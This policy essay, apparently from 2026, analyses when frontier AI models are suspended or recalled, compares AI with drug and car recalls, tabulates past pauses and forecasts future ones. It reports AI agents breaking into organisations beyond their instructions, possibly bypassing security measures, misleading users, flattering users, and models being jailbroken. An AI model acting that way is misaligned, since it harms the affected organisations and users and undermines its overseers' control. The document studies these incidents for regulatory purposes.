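The most serious gap is probably the lack of a test for when a suspended model can return. A law can't list every condition in advance, just as nobody could have written the conditions for the 737 MAX's return before learning what was wrong with MCAS. But it could require officials to publish the conditions within days of a suspension and name the person who will check whether they have been met. Italy's data protection authority did something close to this with ChatGPT in 2023.

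The severity scale also needs an independent judge. A drug company can give its own view of a hazard, but FDA scientists decide the recall's class. CAISI could likewise rate the severity of jailbreaks, and Anthropic's draft scale would then give the developer and the government common terms.

Copying the other industries' timetables would be a mistake, because a model may be obsolete before a year-long investigation ends. The phenformin procedure, in which a senior official suspends the product first and a hearing follows quickly, suits AI better. The official would still have to explain why the ordinary procedure was too slow, as the health secretary did for phenformin by citing estimates of deaths.

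### Whether a jailbreak counts as a defect

Some people object that recall rules don't fit AI because every model has jailbreaks. Developers can't replace a recalled model with one that is impossible to jailbreak, the way a factory can replace a bad batch of pills with a good one. If any jailbreak justified a recall, officials could withdraw every model on the market, as Anthropic warned in June.

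Recall systems already deal with faults that affect every unit. All 950 copies of Cruise's driverless software had the collision defect, and every 737 MAX had the original MCAS. Regulators also accept some risk. Car law covers only "unreasonable" risks, and NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* explains that the agency weighs how often a defect occurs against how severe it could be. Tysabri went back on sale despite a deadly side effect because its benefits justified the risk for some patients.

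Jailbreaks are harder to assess than product defects because people look for them on purpose. Cruise could estimate that a collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. No developer can make such an estimate for a jailbreak, because hardly anyone may use it until someone posts it online and thousands of people copy it the same day. Past frequency is therefore a poor guide, and the assessment has to rest mainly on what an attacker could do with the jailbreak.

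Car regulators have not treated deliberate attacks consistently. In 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and within days Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software, although it knew of no injuries from such attacks. In 2023 state officials asked NHTSA to recall Kia and Hyundai cars that thieves could start using a simple method spread on social media. NHTSA declined, partly because the danger came from criminal conduct, even though some of the thefts had led to fatal crashes. The two companies offered a free software update anyway.

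The Jeep case is the better precedent for AI, since a developer that knows how criminals can misuse its model is often the only one able to fix it. But a duty to fix a fault does not always justify withdrawing the product. A minor jailbreak like Amazon's would be closest to a less serious class of recall, with Anthropic correcting the safeguards while customers kept using Fable 5. A jailbreak that gave ordinary users a working attack on a power grid would belong in Class I, and the developer should suspend access without waiting for a fix.

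## When a developer is likely to suspend access

Regulators of medicines and cars can estimate risks from decades of recalls, but AI developers have held back or withdrawn a well-known model only about a dozen times, and more than half of the cases below date from 2026. The table leaves out training pauses because released models stay available during them. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) makes this point about the latest pause. The table also leaves out Google's removal of Gemma from one website, since developers could still reach the model, and the blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, since the governments imposed them.

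| Date | Model | Trigger | Who decided | Release | Scope | Days until return | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | Fear of fake news and spam | Self | Before | Full-size version | About 9 months | None set in advance |
| Mar 2023 | ChatGPT | Data leak and privacy doubts | Ordered | After | Italy | 29 | Seven published conditions |
| Feb 2024 | Gemini | False historical pictures | Self | After | Pictures of people | About 6 months | A fix that satisfied Google |
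| Jun 2024 | Meta AI | Dispute over training data | Self, alongside a requested training pause | Before | EU | About 9 months | None in writing |
| Feb 2025 | DeepSeek | Privacy inspection | Requested | After | New downloads in South Korea | About 72 | Accepting the regulator's recommendations |
| Apr 2025 | GPT-4o update | Flattery | Self | After | One update, worldwide | Never returned | None |
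| Jan 2026 | Grok | Sexualised pictures of real people | Self, under pressure | After | One kind of picture | Meant to last | None |
| Apr 2026 (announced) | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Self | Before | Worldwide | About 2 months from the announcement, to a successor | Safeguards that Anthropic trusted |
| 12 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jailbreak and suspected Chinese access | Ordered | After | Worldwide | 19 for Fable 5 | Commerce secretary's approval |
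| 26 Jun 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Hacking ability | Requested | Before | Worldwide | 13 | Officials' approval |
| 28 Sep 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Overstepped instructions and misled users | Self | Before | Worldwide | Cancelled | None |
| 30 Sep 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Hacking ability | Self | Before | Worldwide | 13 | Completed outside testing |
| 30 Nov 2026 (disclosed) | New Anthropic models | Weak misuse classifiers | Self | Before | Worldwide | Still held | Better classifiers |

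No developer in these cases withdrew a released frontier model worldwide, without an order, while a government reviewed it. Customers would notice such a withdrawal within minutes, so it has probably never happened. Fable 5 is the only whole model that left the market worldwide after release, and Anthropic had declined to withdraw it voluntarily. OpenAI chose to withdraw its GPT-4o update, but no government was reviewing it, and users got the previous version back.

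Google's delay of Argon's launch came closest to a voluntary pause pending government review. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google would release the model only after US agencies and a small group of partners had finished testing it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic set for itself, trying out its safeguards for Mythos on a weaker model first. Neither case took access away from the public, because neither model had been publicly released.

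### Incidents that did not interrupt access

A list of pauses omits every case in which a developer kept its model running, so it makes pausing look like the normal response to trouble. There were many such cases in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that month.

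Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. The cases varied in severity. The Los Angeles Times reports that agents found developer keys at the US Department of Education but gathered only public information. According to Mint, OpenAI also warned outside organisations about cases in which its models may have bypassed security measures or disrupted an online service.

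KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at other developers by date. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse broke into another company after a testing firm misconfigured an exercise. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords. Google disclosed this in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

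OpenAI responded to its incidents by pausing training, reviewing what its models had done and warning the organisations affected. None of these reports mentions restricting a product that customers were already using. OpenAI did cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had also overstepped its instructions, but it said this was separate from the training pause, according to Digital Trends.

Keeping the products on sale was often reasonable. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face while running a security test, so cutting off customers would not have stopped them. A jailbreak is different because the danger comes from customers' access.

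OpenAI's 19 cases and the seven break-ins by the other three companies' models make 26 incidents, with no reported withdrawal of a released model. The incidents are too varied to give a precise rate, and most come from OpenAI over a few months. Still, the amount of harm done has so far been a poor guide to which models are withdrawn, since the only one withdrawn worldwide was pulled over a jailbreak that had apparently hurt nobody.

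The list may also miss some pauses, because outsiders cannot tell when a developer delays a launch it has not announced.

### What predicts a pause

The best predictor of whether a developer will suspend access is whether the model is already on sale. Five of the seven cases from 2026 were launch holds, in which a model was held back before it went on sale. The other two were X's limit on one kind of picture and the order against Anthropic.

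Once a model has been released, developers are much more willing to pause access if the problem concerns a single feature or region. Five of the six cases after release were limited to a country, a feature or an update. Developers acting on their own never paused more than a feature or an update. Existing users lost access to a whole model only when the developer was under an order, in Italy in 2023 and worldwide in June 2026.

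**A credible threat of an order** helps explain how developers respond to requests. Anthropic declined a request on 12 June, when nobody had yet used an export control against a model. Two weeks later, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. DeepSeek accepted its Korean regulator's recommendation when refusing might have led to a formal investigation. But no visible threat preceded the holds on GPT-2, Mythos Preview or GPT-6.1 Astra, so this factor predicts responses to requested pauses much better than it predicts pauses that developers start themselves.

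**Control of hosting** makes a pause possible and **a fallback model** makes it less disruptive, but neither makes it likely. Every developer that restricted a released model ran the service itself, and most could offer something in its place. But the same was true of the developers that kept their products running through the 2026 incidents, and Anthropic had Opus 4.8 ready when it declined to withdraw Fable 5. These two conditions matter more when they are missing. A start-up with a single model would lose all its sales during a pause, and a developer of open-weight models cannot recall copies it has released.

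The prospect of a quick fix is weak evidence that a developer will suspend access. A fix that takes days ought to encourage a pause, but developers are bad at predicting how long a fix will take. OpenAI could replace the GPT-4o update quickly because it had kept the older version. According to Quartz, it also resolved officials' concerns about GPT-5.6 within two weeks, after sending technical staff to Washington. But Google expected to restore Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in a couple of weeks, and it took six months. Anthropic kept Fable 5 running on 12 June even though the eventual repair was only a new classifier.

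Only one case in the table partly tests the effect of having **rivals under the same limit**. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June both companies were restricting their strongest new models to customers the administration had approved. The shared limit must have made the delay easier for OpenAI to bear, but the threat of an order was also at its height, and we can't separate the two effects from one case. Anthropic has since held back models while its rivals kept selling theirs, so a developer may hold back a model without a shared limit. The White House accord of September could eventually produce such a limit, because the companies that signed it agreed to meet regularly and set standards, according to Business Standard.

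The evidence on **a pending deal or share sale** is mixed. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public when it declined the government's request. OpenAI accepted a request, and when GPT-5.6 went on general sale, Altman confirmed continuing talks about the government taking a stake in the company, Quartz reports. A company that wants something from officials has a reason to please them, while one about to sell shares fears both an outage and a government order. Anthropic disclosed its latest hold eleven days after its shares began trading, but it was also facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes. The estimates below give this predictor no weight.

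### How well forecasters predicted Fable 5's return

People published forecasts during the June suspension, which offers a rare check on how predictable these episodes are. Some forecasts came from prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 57 cents implies a 57% chance. In mid-June, traders on one market, Kalshi, gave Fable 5 a 57% chance of returning before 1 July and a 67% chance of returning before 10 July. It returned on 1 July, missing the first deadline by a day and meeting the second.

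On 18 June, FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) gave a median date of 12 July for the return of access, then moved it to 7 July and later to 9 July. This method weighed four possible motives for the officials' action: politics (52%), worry about foreign access (30%), an honest mistake (10%) and a truly dangerous model (8%). Only the last implied a long wait, until about 18 September. A simpler forecast on 20 June, which did not depend on why officials had acted, was more accurate. Its median was 2 July, one day off, and it gave a 10% chance that Americans would wait beyond 28 August.

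Forecasters did worse at predicting the terms on which access would return. FutureSearch thought that foreigners would probably not regain access in 2026, but they got it back on the same day as Americans. On 17 June, traders on Polymarket, another prediction market, gave a 29.5% chance that officials would lift the ban on foreign use by 30 June, according to CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026). Lutnick lifted it on 30 June. The 33 forecasters in Metaculus' *What will be the access status of Claude Fable and Mythos* gave about a 53% chance that Fable 5 would still be closed, or open only to Americans, on 1 September.

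Their mistake was understandable because the order concerned foreigners, and Anthropic was preparing to verify users' identities from about 8 July, which would have let it readmit Americans first. In another forecast, FutureSearch gave a 40% chance that Americans would regain access before Anthropic had met all the government's demands. Hardly anyone seems to have expected officials to settle for a better classifier and a set of promises, and reopen the model to everyone.

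The suspension's sudden end also surprised traders. On 24 June they put the chance of a return for US customers by the end of the month at 41%, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30* (2026). A similar contract for 3 July later rose from 24 to 99 cents within 24 hours, so traders had thought a return by that date unlikely only a day earlier (Orrery, *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3*). Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said afterwards that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Nobody outside the talks could measure progress towards that.

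One episode can't show whether a forecaster is reliable, since events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. This one does suggest that people following the news can guess the length of a suspension to within a week or two, but not the terms on which it will end. A customer planning for the next suspension would do better to use the pessimistic forecast than the median. In this case the pessimistic forecast was 28 August, eleven weeks after the order.

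### Estimates for the next 12 months

The estimates below cover the period to early December 2027. Each starts from a base rate, the number of past events per year. If events occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in the next year is 1 − *e*^(−*r*). The records are so short that the adjustments matter as much as the formula, and the ranges are judgements.

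The estimated chance of a **launch hold at the US government's request is 50–70%**. In a launch hold, the government asks a developer to delay or limit a frontier model's general release, the developer agrees, and the public finds out. This has happened once, with GPT-5.6, in the six months since the executive order of 2 June. That rate of two a year implies an 86% chance of at least one hold in a year. Counting from ChatGPT's launch four years ago lowers the chance to 22%, but officials had no system for reviewing launches during most of that time, so the higher figure is the better starting point.

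No such request has come to light since the White House finished its framework in August, although developers have launched at least six strong models since then: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. This is weak evidence of a change. These six, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 make eight launches since the executive order, and officials publicly limited one of them. If the true rate were one in eight, there would be about a 45% chance of seeing no limits in six launches.

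The estimate is below 86% mainly because officials can now raise concerns before a developer announces a date, and because developers are holding back some models themselves. President Trump has also said that the country won't be "putting on brakes", according to the Los Angeles Times. Faster progress raises the estimate because it brings more launches and more capable models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The estimate would be higher if it counted secret requests.

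**The estimated chance of an ordered withdrawal is 20–35%.** In this scenario, a binding order leads a developer to withdraw a released frontier model from at least one whole country. The table has two cases in four years, ChatGPT in Italy and Fable 5, which implies a 39% chance per year. Including a borderline third case, Italy's 2025 order restricting DeepSeek's use of Italians' data, raises that to 53%.

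Several changes since June make an order less likely. Developers have seen what can follow a refusal, so they will more often agree to a request, and Anthropic has promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic says it is also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Two other factors make an order more likely. The European Commission gained the power to order a withdrawal in August, and Lutnick has kept the right to reimpose his controls. For a worldwide withdrawal like Fable 5's, the base rate is one in four years, or 22%, and the same adjustments lower it to about 8–15%.

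**A true self-suspension after release has an estimated probability of 2–5%.** This means a developer withdraws a whole frontier model worldwide while a government reviews it, without any official ordering or requesting the step. There are no past cases, but that doesn't make the probability zero. Statisticians often count half an event when none has occurred, which over four years gives about 12% a year. That figure reflects the convention more than any evidence, and the 26 incidents are a good reason to go well below it. Developers had plenty of occasions to withdraw a model and took narrower steps each time, and such steps will usually remain less disruptive for them.

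The estimate stays above zero because a future jailbreak could be too broad for a classifier to contain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all recently cancelled or delayed launches for safety reasons, which makes it easier to imagine one of them withdrawing a model.

Two related events are more likely. There is perhaps a 5–10% chance that a developer withdraws a released frontier model worldwide because officials asked. Anthropic declined the only known request of this kind, but an order followed, and the next developer would remember that. Developers will quite probably withdraw another feature or update on their own, as they did with image generation in Gemini and Grok and with the GPT-4o update. Three such cases in four years suggest a 53% chance. A report that a company has "paused its AI" may well refer to one of these events.

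| Event | Signs that would raise the estimate | Signs that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested launch hold | A developer announces a date before officials finish their review, or a model reaches the top danger grade in a new field such as biology | The White House publishes its thresholds, or several top models launch on the dates their developers announced |
| Ordered withdrawal | A developer publicly refuses a request, the Commission opens a formal evaluation of a model, or Commerce sends another developer a letter | A court rules that using a hosted model is not an export, or officials adopt a shared severity scale for jailbreaks |
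| True self-suspension | Attackers use a broad jailbreak that classifiers can't stop, or a developer publishes a plan that names who can withdraw a model | A developer contains a severe jailbreak while its model stays online, or one that paused voluntarily receives an order anyway |

A public refusal would be the most informative of these signs, since the only order against a frontier model in the United States came within hours of one. The FRONTIER Act is harder to interpret. If Congress passed it, the commerce secretary would have clearer power to suspend models, and orders would be easier to issue and defend in court. But developers would then have more reason to agree when officials asked, so requested pauses might increase while orders stayed rare.
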